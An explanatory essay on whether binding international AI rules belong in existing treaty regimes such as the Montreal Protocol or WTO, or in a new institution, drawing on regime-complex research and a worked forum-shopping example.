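# Embedding AI governance in existing treaty regimes or building a separate one

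## The two options and the forms between them

Governments that want binding international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have two ways to make them. One is embedding, which some writers call mainstreaming. This means adding AI obligations to existing treaties and organisations, such as those for trade, arms control, the environment and human rights. The other is to negotiate a treaty for AI alone and create a separate institution to run it, with its own mandate, members and procedures.

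In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework could be part of an existing treaty regime or separate from all of them. The United States is wary of both options. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That overview describes three concurrent efforts: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to every member.

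Embedding AI governance in existing regimes is different from decentralising it, though the two are easily confused. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses "centralisation" to mean the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental governance is divided among hundreds of agreements. States could centralise AI governance by embedding every AI duty in one existing organisation, or leave it decentralised by founding a new AI body that becomes one of a dozen working on the issue.

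### What a treaty regime is

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for how states make, read and change treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty can have any title, including "convention", "protocol" or "agreement". A state becomes a party by consenting, usually through ratification, the formal act by which it accepts the treaty's duties. It must then perform those duties in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

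A state that does not join a treaty has no obligations under it unless it accepts them in writing, though a treaty rule can become customary law, which can also bind states that have not joined. This matters for AI because a few countries host most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. If a developer's home state has not joined, the treaty does not require that state to control the developer.

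A regime is broader than a treaty. Cihon and his co-authors use a standard political science definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which expectations converge in one area of international relations. In practice, a regime usually includes a treaty, a regular meeting of its parties, a secretariat and a growing body of later decisions.

The ozone regime is a useful example because its parties have tried several ways of adding duties. They concluded a general convention in 1985 and the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in 1987. They then changed the protocol's text at eight meetings between 1990 and 2018.

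### Adding a duty to an existing regime

The lightest option is for states to agree that a duty in an existing treaty covers AI, without changing the treaty's text. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such agreement. In principle, all the parties must therefore agree, but none has to ratify anything, and the new interpretation applies to all of them.

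Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues for starting with existing international law. Most international rules are technology-neutral, and the essay cites the International Court of Justice, which affirmed that the ban on the use of force covers all weapons, whatever technology they use. A new treaty takes time and political will, developers may outpace it, and states seeking consensus may weaken standards that already apply. These are fair points about general duties, but a duty to prevent harm, even read broadly, does not set a capability threshold or specify who should carry out evaluations.

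Next comes a decision or guideline of the parties, adopted at one of their meetings. Usually this is only advice. It binds nobody, although a decision that all the parties support may count as a later agreement on what the treaty means. Some treaties go further and give the meeting power to bind. The Montreal Protocol is one of them. Its parties can tighten the limits on production and consumption of substances already on its lists, by the following steps:

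- the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting;
- the parties make every effort to reach consensus;
- if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it, provided that majority includes most of the developing-country parties voting and most of the others;
- the decision binds all parties, the outvoted included, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

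Each state consented to such adjustments in advance, when it joined the Montreal Protocol, so they take effect quickly by the standards of treaty law. The parties adopted a set of cuts in London on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). However, adjustments apply only to substances already on the protocol's lists. To add a new one, the parties must use the slower amendment procedure.

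A third option is a plurilateral agreement, in which some members of an organisation accept extra duties within its framework that bind only those who join. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general conditions. The parent treaty must not prohibit the agreement, and the agreement must not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the treaty's purpose. Its members must also normally notify the other parties. An agreement among ten states to test their own models more strictly would probably meet these conditions, but an agreement to shut out other members' untested models might not if the parent treaty guarantees market access. An organisation's own rules can be stricter, and can include a veto for members who stay outside the agreement.

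An amendment changes the treaty itself. Every party may help negotiate it and then decides whether to accept it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes amendments as needing every party's consent where the treaty has no procedure of its own. But under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it, and the old text continues to govern that party's dealings with the others. Under either rule, a state takes on the new duty only if it consents or has already accepted a procedure that can bind it without its consent.

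Many treaties have their own amendment procedure. For changes to the ozone convention, the parties try for consensus and can fall back on a three-fourths vote, as the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), the East German law gazette, shows. States then ratify the adopted amendment one by one, which can take years. In Kigali in October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records that 169 parties had accepted the amendment by 7 November 2025 and urges the rest to follow. Pakistan ratified it in October 2025 and became bound only on 20 January 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Nine years would be a long time to wait for the last parties to accept an AI amendment if they included the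 countries that build the models.

Amendments can still deal with new technology. Cihon and his colleagues mention that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic was updated to cover autonomous vehicles. That was a narrow change to a treaty that was already about driving.

The most demanding route is a protocol, a further treaty attached to an existing one. An optional protocol must be ratified separately and applies only to states that ratify it. The Treaty Collection's guide calls the outcome a "two-tier system", in which only some parties to the main treaty have additional obligations. Its example is the 1966 Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

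The forms from reinterpretation to protocol are ordered by how much new law they create, but those that create more are not necessarily harder to agree on politically. States can often conclude a protocol without the parties that dislike it, whereas a single refusal can block an amendment that needs every party's consent.

### Building something separate

A framework convention is the least demanding form of separate regime. States agree on principles, regular meetings and a secretariat, and leave the detailed duties to later protocols. Under Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the parties undertook to research the problem and to formulate agreed measures "with a view to the adoption of protocols and annexes". The hard limits came in the Montreal Protocol. States consent to the framework and to each protocol separately, so a state can join the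 framework without accepting any protocol. This makes joining easy, but a framework convention by itself may oblige a state to do little beyond cooperating.

The second step can also be slow. The ozone states took two and a half years to go from a convention to a signed protocol. Cihon and colleagues cite a slower case, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

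A full regulatory agency requires states to agree on more at the outset. Its founding treaty, often called a statute, sets up a permanent body with staff, a budget and defined powers, which might include writing standards or sending inspectors. The familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. States consent by ratifying the statute. The agency can then impose duties on members only as far as the statute allows, and it cannot impose any on non-members. Most of the bargaining is therefore over what powers the statute grants, and a state that fears the agency has reason to limit them or not join.

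In a club, a deliberately small group of states with similar views, or with most of the relevant industry, agree among themselves and perhaps admit others later. Small groups can agree faster. Cihon and his co-authors compare two rounds of tariff talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to a 26% cut in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to a 38% cut. The later round also covered far more than tariffs, so the number of parties alone does not explain the difference. The drawback of a club is that states outside it carry on as before.

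Clubs also tend to settle for promises that are not legally binding. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. States often call a text a "declaration" to signal that they do not intend legal obligations, and nothing in this one suggests otherwise.

None of these forms has to cover all of AI. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal essay, favours targeted regimes for specific problems, using armed conflict as its example, because a narrower subject leaves states less to disagree about. So a separate institution could have a smaller remit than an existing one that takes on AI.

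### New text and new institution are different questions

Debates about the two options often conflate whether to write new law with whether to create a new body to administer the law, though states can make these choices independently. Just Security's essay separates the question of which forum should apply the rules from the question of what the rules are.

The legal text and the institution can each be old or new, and all four combinations are possible. The parties to the Montreal Protocol use an old text and an old institution when they tighten an existing limit through their existing meeting. An agency with its own statute is a new institution with a new text. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation founded in 1949, has a convention on AI, which is a new text in an old institution. The parties to an existing arms treaty would do the reverse if they set up a technical office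 to examine AI models under clauses drafted decades ago.

Distinguishing the treaty text from the organisation that hosts it helps in sorting objections. The objection that negotiation takes too long concerns new text, and it applies almost equally whether an old organisation or a new one hosts the talks. If the secretariat has nobody who can evaluate a model, the problem lies with the old institution, and even a perfectly drafted protocol would not fix it. States that place a new treaty in an old organisation avoid having to found a new one, but they may take on its voting habits, its budget disputes and its reputation among countries that never joined.

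### A sample obligation and four questions

It is hard to compare a trade agreement with an arms treaty in the abstract. A single concrete duty makes it easier. Suppose states agree on a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which an AI model could do very serious harm, and each accepts the following for any model that crosses it:

- independent evaluators test the model before its developer deploys it;
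- the state reports serious incidents to the other states;
- the developer halts deployment until the evaluators have cleared the model;
- other states can verify all of this.

This sample obligation is a test case. Most of it resembles the requests in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which does not include the halt.

Wherever the duty is placed, each state would have to impose the testing and the halt through its domestic law, because treaties create duties for states, while companies build most frontier models. Under the Montreal Protocol, similarly, "each Party shall ensure" that its national production stays under the limit, and each decides how to regulate its own factories. Drafters would also have to say whether "deploys" covers internal use. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees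 it, and a rule that applies only on public release would miss that period.

The answers to four questions show how far a given regime could accommodate the sample obligation. The Paris Declaration is not a treaty, but it can serve as a test case for these questions.

A regime's founding text limits what its parties can do in its name, so a duty that only partly fits that text may lose its most important part. The declaration covers independent evaluation and incident reporting. The developers also commit to being able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, but nobody commits to holding a model back until an evaluator clears it.

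An AI governance regime with many members is of little use if it does not bind the home states of the leading developers. Japan, France, Canada and the United Kingdom signed in Paris, but the United States and China did not, and the signatures of American companies do not commit the American government.

How long states would need to add the duty depends on the route they choose. Under the ozone treaties, this has taken from about eight months for a binding decision to more than nine years for the last ratifications of an amendment. The signatories in Paris finished in a day and could add a halt as quickly, but, like what they signed, it would have no legal force.

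Regimes differ in who checks compliance and what follows a breach. A regime may rely on states to report on themselves, or it may have inspectors, a court or trade penalties. Under the text on Government.nl, national authorities and third-party evaluators check compliance within each country. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help, but they gave no state the right to examine another's developers and set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

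## Regime complexes: how overlapping institutions behave

States will be adding the sample obligation to a field where many institutions already claim a role, whether they embed it in an existing regime or build a new body for it. Political scientists call such a field a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. They developed the idea by studying seeds and climate change and later applied it to AI. The older cases are useful because enough time has passed to see how they turned out.

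### What counts as a regime complex

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex". Each institution in a complex has its own agreement, forum and participants. A decision in one forum does not automatically extend to the others or clearly override them. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) reviews the next fifteen years of research and treats this lack of hierarchy as the central feature. A court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which of two rules prevails within a country, but there is generally no agreed way to do so between treaties.

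Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes on a continuum, which helps to tell them apart from other arrangements:

- In a single integrated regime, one set of comprehensive rules covers the subject. Trade was close to this until about 2000.
- In a nested hierarchy, there are several agreements but some take precedence over others. The ozone convention and its protocol have this structure.
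- In a regime complex, narrower institutions overlap and affect one another, but no overall structure ranks them.
- In a fully fragmented field, the institutions have few links or none, and there is no identifiable core.

The institutions in a regime complex are connected, so a change in one alters what states can do in the others.

Scholars disagree about how closely connected regimes must be to form a regime complex. Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young, in *Regime Complexes* (2013), count only networks of three or more regimes that share a subject, have overlapping members and interact in ways people recognise as potentially problematic. They dropped the condition that there be no hierarchy, calling it ambiguous and unnecessary. Alter and Raustiala restored that condition, but they consider overlapping claims to authority a sufficient connection because they expect clashes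 to follow sooner or later. A new AI body would join the complex under their definition as soon as it claimed authority over the subject, but under the narrower 2013 definition only when its work began to cause friction with that of other bodies.

### The case of plant genetic resources

Raustiala and Victor built their argument on the rules for plant genetic resources, which include seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history anyone could take a sample, and nobody owned the genetic material in it. During the twentieth century governments replaced this open system with state and private ownership, working through five international institutions and never negotiating the whole subject at once.

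Plant breeders were the first to gain rights, under the UPOV convention, which a group of mainly industrialised states concluded in 1961. It gave breeders limited property rights over new varieties, but wild plants remained free for anyone to use, including the breeders. Genetic engineering then made both new varieties and wild plants more valuable. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and American firms began to press for similar protection abroad.

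Developing countries objected that they supplied raw material for free and then had to pay for the products. In 1983 they turned to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where they held a majority. Its members adopted a non-binding undertaking that declared all plant genetic resources, including improved varieties, a common heritage that should be available without restriction. Eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations. In 1989 FAO members agreed on an interpretation vague enough for most of these countries to join, although the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out.

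That compromise was out of date within two years. Developing countries had come to see their forests as a source of income, especially after the drug company Merck made a deal in 1991 to search for useful genes in Costa Rica. They now wanted national ownership instead of common heritage. FAO members accepted this in a 1991 annex, and the Convention on Biological Diversity made it treaty law in 1992. The convention also requires states to share the benefits of genetic resources with the countries that provide them. The United States opposed that requirement, which is partly why it did not ratify the convention.

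Meanwhile, trade ministers from nearly all the same states were completing an agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, as part of the new WTO. Members had to protect plant varieties with patents or some other effective system, and the WTO's procedure for settling disputes applied. The negotiators could not agree on what the other system should be, so they left the choice to each state and planned a review for 1998. That review had barely started by the end of 2003.

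Environment ministers had thus accepted a duty to share benefits while trade ministers from the same governments accepted a duty to protect inventions, and nobody had settled how the two duties fitted together. This created a practical problem for the international gene banks, which hold seed samples for breeders everywhere. They tried ignoring the biodiversity convention, but that angered developing countries. They also tried separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but that was expensive, and close to impossible for modern varieties bred from dozens of strains. After about a decade of argument, FAO members concluded a new treaty that placed 35 food crops and 29 feed crops in a shared pool. Companies that sell products based on the pool pay part of their profits into a fund.

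Several patterns in this history bear on AI. Negotiators usually had to work around existing rules. The TRIPS drafters had to fit their text around breeders' rights, the FAO undertaking and a biodiversity treaty still under negotiation, and they settled for a broad formula. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol had no earlier rules on ozone-depleting chemicals to work around, so they could set precise limits and dates. Raustiala and Victor found that large negotiations with a public deadline tended to produce broad formulas. Specialised forums moved quickly when the main states agreed and did very little otherwise.

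A broad formula would weaken the sample obligation. If negotiators could agree only that states "shall ensure appropriate evaluation" of powerful models, each developer's home state would decide what was appropriate, and the capability threshold and the halt could both disappear in practice.

Some of the conflicts were deliberate. Governments engaged in forum shopping, and at times they wrote a rule in one institution to contradict a rule in another, a tactic Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency". An obvious contradiction puts the subject on the agenda of later talks, so a state that lost in one forum can use another to reopen the question. Raustiala and Victor present the seed case as an illustration of how complexes develop and concede that it is unusually intricate, so it cannot show how often these patterns occur elsewhere.

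### When a loose complex may be better than one treaty

Keohane and Victor applied the concept to climate change in a draft of an article they published in 2011. The UN climate convention has almost universal membership, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Alongside the convention, the United States started a six-country technology partnership and later a forum of sixteen large emitters, the G20 agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and the World Bank brought climate into its ordinary lending. Some studies have concluded that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty about ozone, did more to limit warming gases than Kyoto.

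This last example favours embedding, since an older treaty with working procedures outperformed the one states had written for the purpose. But Keohane and Victor also identify a drawback to using an existing institution, because its membership and its members' expectations are already largely fixed.

They expect a comprehensive regime only when nearly all the most powerful actors have similar interests across a broad subject. Otherwise they expect a complex, for three reasons. The functional reason is that "climate change" is many problems, from measuring emissions to paying for adaptation, and no single institution suits them all. The strategic reason is that states satisfied with a small arrangement see little to gain from bargaining it away, although leading states still want links between issues. The organisational reason is that states that act early build institutions to suit themselves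 and then resist changing them. The European Union, for example, had designed its domestic policies around binding targets and emissions trading, and found other approaches hard to adopt.

They prefer a complex only under certain conditions. They compare it with any comprehensive regime that is politically feasible, which may be much weaker than the treaty its supporters have in mind. They think a complex has the advantage when uncertainty is high and policy is changing quickly. It also helps when the most demanding commitments depend on one another but governments differ widely in their interest and ability to carry them out. In those conditions, states can try different approaches and adapt. Even then, the complex has to meet six standards: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to follow), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (the quality of the knowledge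 behind the rules).

AI meets the conditions about uncertainty and divergent governments fairly well, but it is less clear that it presents the same kind of problem as climate change. When only some states cut their emissions, the cuts still help. Keohane and Victor contrast this with geoengineering that reflects sunlight away from the Earth, where one actor might do too much alone and the task is to make action harder. The halt in the sample obligation resembles the geoengineering case. If a single unsafe deployment could cause a catastrophe, rules that covered most developers would still leave a serious part of the risk.

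Keohane and Victor also describe cases where cooperation works despite such difficulties. Under the convention on pollution from ships, states could keep ships that broke the rules out of major ports, and compliance rose sharply. Under the North Pacific fur seal treaty, a few countries could watch one another and retaliate against cheating. Because there are few frontier developers, the fur seal model is attractive for AI, provided the states concerned can find out what each developer is doing.

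### Fragmentation that helps and fragmentation that hurts

Overlap does not have to produce conflict. Frank Biermann, Philipp Pattberg, Harro van Asselt and Fariborz Zelli, in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (2009), sorted fragmented fields by how closely the institutions are linked, whether their core norms clash, and whether the main actors support the same bodies. They distinguished the following:

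- Synergistic fragmentation: almost all the important actors support one core institution, and the others have close ties to it and compatible norms. The ozone treaties are an example.
- Cooperative fragmentation: the ties are looser and some important actors remain outside the core institution, but they still cooperate and the core norms do not openly conflict. The climate regime after the United States rejected Kyoto is the usual case.
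- Conflictive fragmentation: the institutions have few ties, their norms contradict each other and major actors back different ones. The biodiversity convention and TRIPS had this relationship over plant genetic resources.

These categories are more informative for the sample obligation than the number of institutions. A trade organisation, a standards body and a safety agency could divide the work of testing models if they all accepted the same threshold and the same evaluators. Two agencies would be enough to defeat the obligation if the United States supported one, China supported the other, and each approved models that the other had blocked.

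### What treaty law offers when rules conflict

A few international rules are meant to outrank others. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties, and a small number of peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, override any treaty. Alter and Raustiala point out that even these rules meet resistance, citing the Kadi case, about a Saudi businessman whose assets European governments had frozen on the Security Council's instructions. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him because it violated his fundamental rights under European law.

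No such ranking exists among ordinary treaties. Lawyers have three main tools for deciding which rule applies.

Negotiators can write a conflict clause into a treaty, stating that it gives way to another treaty or prevails over it. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives effect to a clause by which a treaty yields. A conflict clause is the most reliable tool when the drafters can agree on which treaty should prevail, but often they cannot. The negotiators of the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in genetically modified organisms, argued at length over a "savings clause" to protect WTO rules. They adopted a preamble with language for each side, which says that the protocol does not change rights under existing agreements, and then that this is not meant to subordinate the protocol to them.

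Under the later-law rule, when two treaties on the same subject have the same parties, the earlier treaty continues to apply only where it is compatible with the later one. The reasoning is that the same states have changed their minds. Lawyers can still dispute whether a trade treaty and an AI safety treaty concern the same subject.

Under the principle of *lex specialis*, a rule made for a particular situation prevails over a general one. The Vienna Convention does not contain this principle, but courts and lawyers use it widely. It can conflict with the principle that later law prevails over earlier law. If states adopted a broad AI convention after a narrow rule on one kind of AI weapon, the convention would prevail under the later-law principle, but the weapons rule would prevail under *lex specialis*. Raustiala and Victor describe these doctrines as often vague in application and report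 that substantial controversy remains when treaties conflict.

The tools are weakest when the two treaties have different parties, as is likely for AI. Suppose three states belong to a trade treaty that guarantees access for one another's software. Two of them later join an AI treaty that requires them to keep out any frontier model that independent evaluators have not cleared. Under Article 30, the AI treaty governs relations between those two. The trade treaty still governs their relations with the third state, because it is the only treaty all three have accepted.

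If a developer in the third state then offers an untested model, the members of the AI treaty would break that treaty by admitting it. Blocking the model would break the trade treaty, unless the trade treaty contains an exception that covers the case. Article 30 determines which treaty applies between each pair of states, but it does not release a state from its obligations under the other treaty.

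A WTO panel faced a related problem in 2006, when it ruled on a challenge by the United States, Canada and Argentina to European restrictions on genetically modified crops. The Europeans wanted the panel to read WTO rules in light of the Biosafety Protocol. The panel decided that it did not have to, because some WTO members, including the three complainants, were not parties to the protocol. By the same logic, a country that hosts frontier developers and stays out of an AI treaty would keep all its older treaty rights against the countries that join.

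### What researchers have found about AI

Research on the institutions that govern AI is recent. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) observed that political scientists had concentrated on uses of AI and paid less attention to the emerging structure of global regulation. An earlier survey, *Mapping global AI governance*, sorted initiatives by who was driving them and by whether they took place within the existing governance architecture. The second distinction is close to the choice between embedding and building. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a regime complex was more likely than any single institution, although OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General had both favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

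The largest mapping so far is *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. They coded more than a hundred institutions, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), in which Guey, Bougault and colleagues build on their work. In an earlier conference paper with a new dataset covering 2015 to 2024, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith proposed mapping such a complex by its scale, diversity, density and degree of hierarchy.

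Guey and colleagues report that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division of labour. Each finding is a problem for the sample obligation. Without a hierarchy, no institution can settle a disagreement about whether a model has passed its tests. The concentration in Europe is a poor match for an industry whose leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. Where institutions have not divided up the work, several may publish principles while none takes on expensive verification.

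Guey and colleagues examined what the institutions stand for, which the larger study did not cover. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and bodies to represent Western and like-minded groups, the UN system, the regional strategies of developing countries and initiatives led by China. They recorded who may join each one and scored its formality from 0 to 5, with one point each for a secretariat, a budget, a published charter, voting rules and a fixed membership.

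To measure orientation, they scored the emphasis that each founding text places on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score indicates an emphasis on rights and safety, and a positive score an emphasis on sovereignty and development. The table shows ten of the fifteen cases, as coded by Guey and colleagues.

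| Instrument or body | Who may join | Orientation | Formality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed) | any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | club | +2.0 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | regional | +1.5 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | club | −1.0 | 2 |
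| OECD AI Principles | states with relevant capability | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | states with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | states with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 5 |

The four bodies that the study codes as screening members by shared values scored between −1.0 and −1.5, while the four open to every state scored between 0 and +2.0. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance, with China's proposed organization as the first standing body designed to anchor it. They argue that no established global institution combines a focus on development with open membership and no values test. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership, already works on the digital divide, but they exclude it because they consider it a technical agency rather than a general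 rule-making body for AI. The gap they found depends partly on that distinction.

The index is tilted towards positive scores because it adds three groups of principles and subtracts two. Scores can run from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full emphasis to all five groups would score +1. UNESCO's score of +1.0 may therefore reflect broad coverage rather than a leaning towards sovereignty. The formality score does not measure legal force. For example, the OECD principles, a non-binding recommendation, and the Council of Europe convention, a treaty, both received a 4.

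Founding statements are also uneven evidence. Guey and colleagues coded the Chinese-led organization while it was still a proposal, so they had only a declaration of its aims, while several of the comparison cases had negotiated legal texts. A declaration can promise openness and development before anyone has agreed on who will pay or how members will vote. They acknowledge this, and also that they did not formally test whether other coders would reach the same scores. They list predictions for others to check, including that the organization's members will overlap little with those of the Global Partnership on AI, which screens members by shared values.

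### How far the concept reaches

Some writers doubt that the concept of a regime complex covers the most dangerous part of AI governance. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that commercial AI has a regime complex of standards bodies, regulators and company boards, but argues that military and strategic AI does not. It sees NATO and Chinese military programmes, or American export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency, as opposing security efforts with no shared problem to connect them. This objection is serious for a halt on frontier models, because the same model can be both a commercial product and a strategic asset. But it may be overstated, since rivals can share an interest in preventing accidents even when they compete on everything else, and a treaty on that narrow interest would overlap with the commercial rules.

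Even where the concept of a regime complex fits, it describes the existing institutions a new rule would operate among and does not show that they work. Scholars disagree about whether regime complexes produce better results than single institutions. Some see useful flexibility and expertise, while others see inconsistent duties that states can exploit. The AI mappings cannot settle this disagreement, because a body's membership and stated aims do not show whether any developer tested a model more carefully because of that body.

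Of Keohane and Victor's standards, determinacy is the hardest for the sample obligation to meet, because a developer needs one answer about whether it may deploy. If an embedded trade rule accepted one evaluator's approval and a separate AI agency required another's, the same release could comply with the trade rule and violate the agency's requirement. States that wanted both institutions would have to agree in advance whose clearance ends the halt and write that agreement into both texts.

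## Forum shopping and rival institutions

If two institutions can each clear the same AI model for release, a government can send its developers to whichever is more likely to approve it. Critics of embedding fear that adding AI rules to several existing regimes would give governments many such choices. But there are other ways to use overlapping institutions, and these have sometimes produced stronger rules.

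### Four strategies

Forum shopping means choosing, among institutions that could handle a matter, the one most likely to give the result one wants. It is familiar in trade because countries that share a regional agreement usually belong to the WTO as well and can often complain in either place. Mexico challenged American tariffs on brooms before a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement, while the United States challenged Canada's rules on magazines at the WTO. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, considers both disputes and argues that governments also think about the precedent a ruling would set. A regional ruling sets a precedent for dealings with a few partners, while a WTO ruling sets one for dealings with all of them. A government therefore considers whether it will want to use the ruling against other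 countries later or will have it used against itself, and some governments would rather set no precedent.

In regime shifting, a group of states moves rule-making to another existing institution to change the rules. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, describes this strategy in the dispute over TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Developing countries had been outmanoeuvred at the WTO, so they took the question of patents to bodies with other priorities, such as the World Health Organization. There they obtained statements that weighed patents against public health, which they used to negotiate exceptions at the WTO. Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish regime shifting, which aims to reshape the whole system of rules, from forum shopping, which seeks a favourable decision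 on one problem.

Raustiala and Victor found strategic inconsistency, or deliberate contradiction, in the rules on seeds. The drafters of the biodiversity convention, for example, included language that a government could read as placing patents below conservation and development. A government that dislikes the TRIPS rule can say that it is following the convention instead.

Competitive regime creation goes further, because a dissatisfied group builds a new institution to challenge an existing one. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) gives renewable energy as one example. Germany considered the International Energy Agency too attached to fossil fuels, so it led the founding of a separate renewable energy agency, with support from Denmark and Spain. Seventy-five states signed up in January 2009, despite resistance from the older agency's secretariat and the United States.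 Within four years the United States had signed too, and the older agency had become more positive about renewables.

A state can shop for a forum by itself, without trying to change any institution. Faude and Parizek (2020) point out in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* that regime shifting and competitive regime creation need a group of like-minded states. One strategy can lead to another, as when a group tries an existing alternative institution, finds it unsatisfactory and then builds its own.

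### A worked example

Suppose a state must choose between two forums for AI rules. In Forum A, independent evaluators must clear a powerful model before its release. Forum B accepts the developer's own test results. Joining A brings the state benefits worth 10 and burdens worth 6 from outside testing and delays, for a net gain of 4. Joining B brings benefits worth 7 and burdens worth 2, for a net gain of 5. The state picks B, even though A offers larger benefits.

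A's members then decide to reserve access to their markets for one another. Until now the state has had this access, worth 2, whichever forum it joined, so both benefit figures included it. Staying in B would now lose the state that 2, leaving B worth only 3, so the state returns to A.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 10 | 7 |
| Costs | 6 | 2 |
| Net value | 4 | 5 |
| Net value once A's members reserve market access | 4 | 3 |
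| Net value if B's members do the same | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, B's members retaliate by closing their own markets to members of A. If access to those markets is also worth 2 to the state, the state goes back to B.

The example assumes that the state can join only one forum, knows all the figures and can measure them in one unit. It also assumes that a forum's value does not depend on who else joins, although a safety regime is worth more when more developers' home states belong to it. For the example to hold, A's members must be willing to lose some trade, and their existing trade treaties must allow them to shut a partner out. The state counts only its own gains and losses, so the table omits the danger that its untested models pose to other countries. A choice that is sensible for one state can therefore be bad for everyone.

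### Does embedding invite forum shopping?

The objection to embedding rests on four premises:

- several forums have a claim to govern the same AI matter;
- their rules differ in strictness;
- states can choose among them;
- the choice weakens the rules.

If all four hold, every regime that takes on AI duties gives a reluctant government another way out.

Many forums claim a role in AI, but a forum offers an alternative to the sample obligation only if its approval has some effect, and much of what AI bodies produce is advice. Alter and Meunier report the view of Christina Davis, a political scientist who studies trade, that real opportunities to forum-shop may be less common than scholars imagine. The number of opportunities also depends on how states embed the obligation. Placing it in trade law alone creates one forum for it, but states create a choice of forums themselves if they put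 one version in trade law, another in an arms treaty and a third in a human rights convention.

Those versions would probably differ in strictness, because different ministries would negotiate each one. But governments consider more than strictness. If Busch is right about precedent, a government thinking of complaining about another country's untested model would first ask whether the ruling could be used against its own developers. The United States and China might each prefer a forum whose rulings reach few countries, or not complain at all.

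States have unequal power to choose the forum, as the origins of TRIPS show. In the 1980s American companies sought stronger patent protection through the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote. Developing countries blocked them, so the United States and its allies moved the issue into the trade negotiations that created the WTO. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries thought they could confine the talks mainly to counterfeit goods. They ended up with a take-it-or-leave-it draft, and refusing it meant losing the tariff cuts in the rest of the package.

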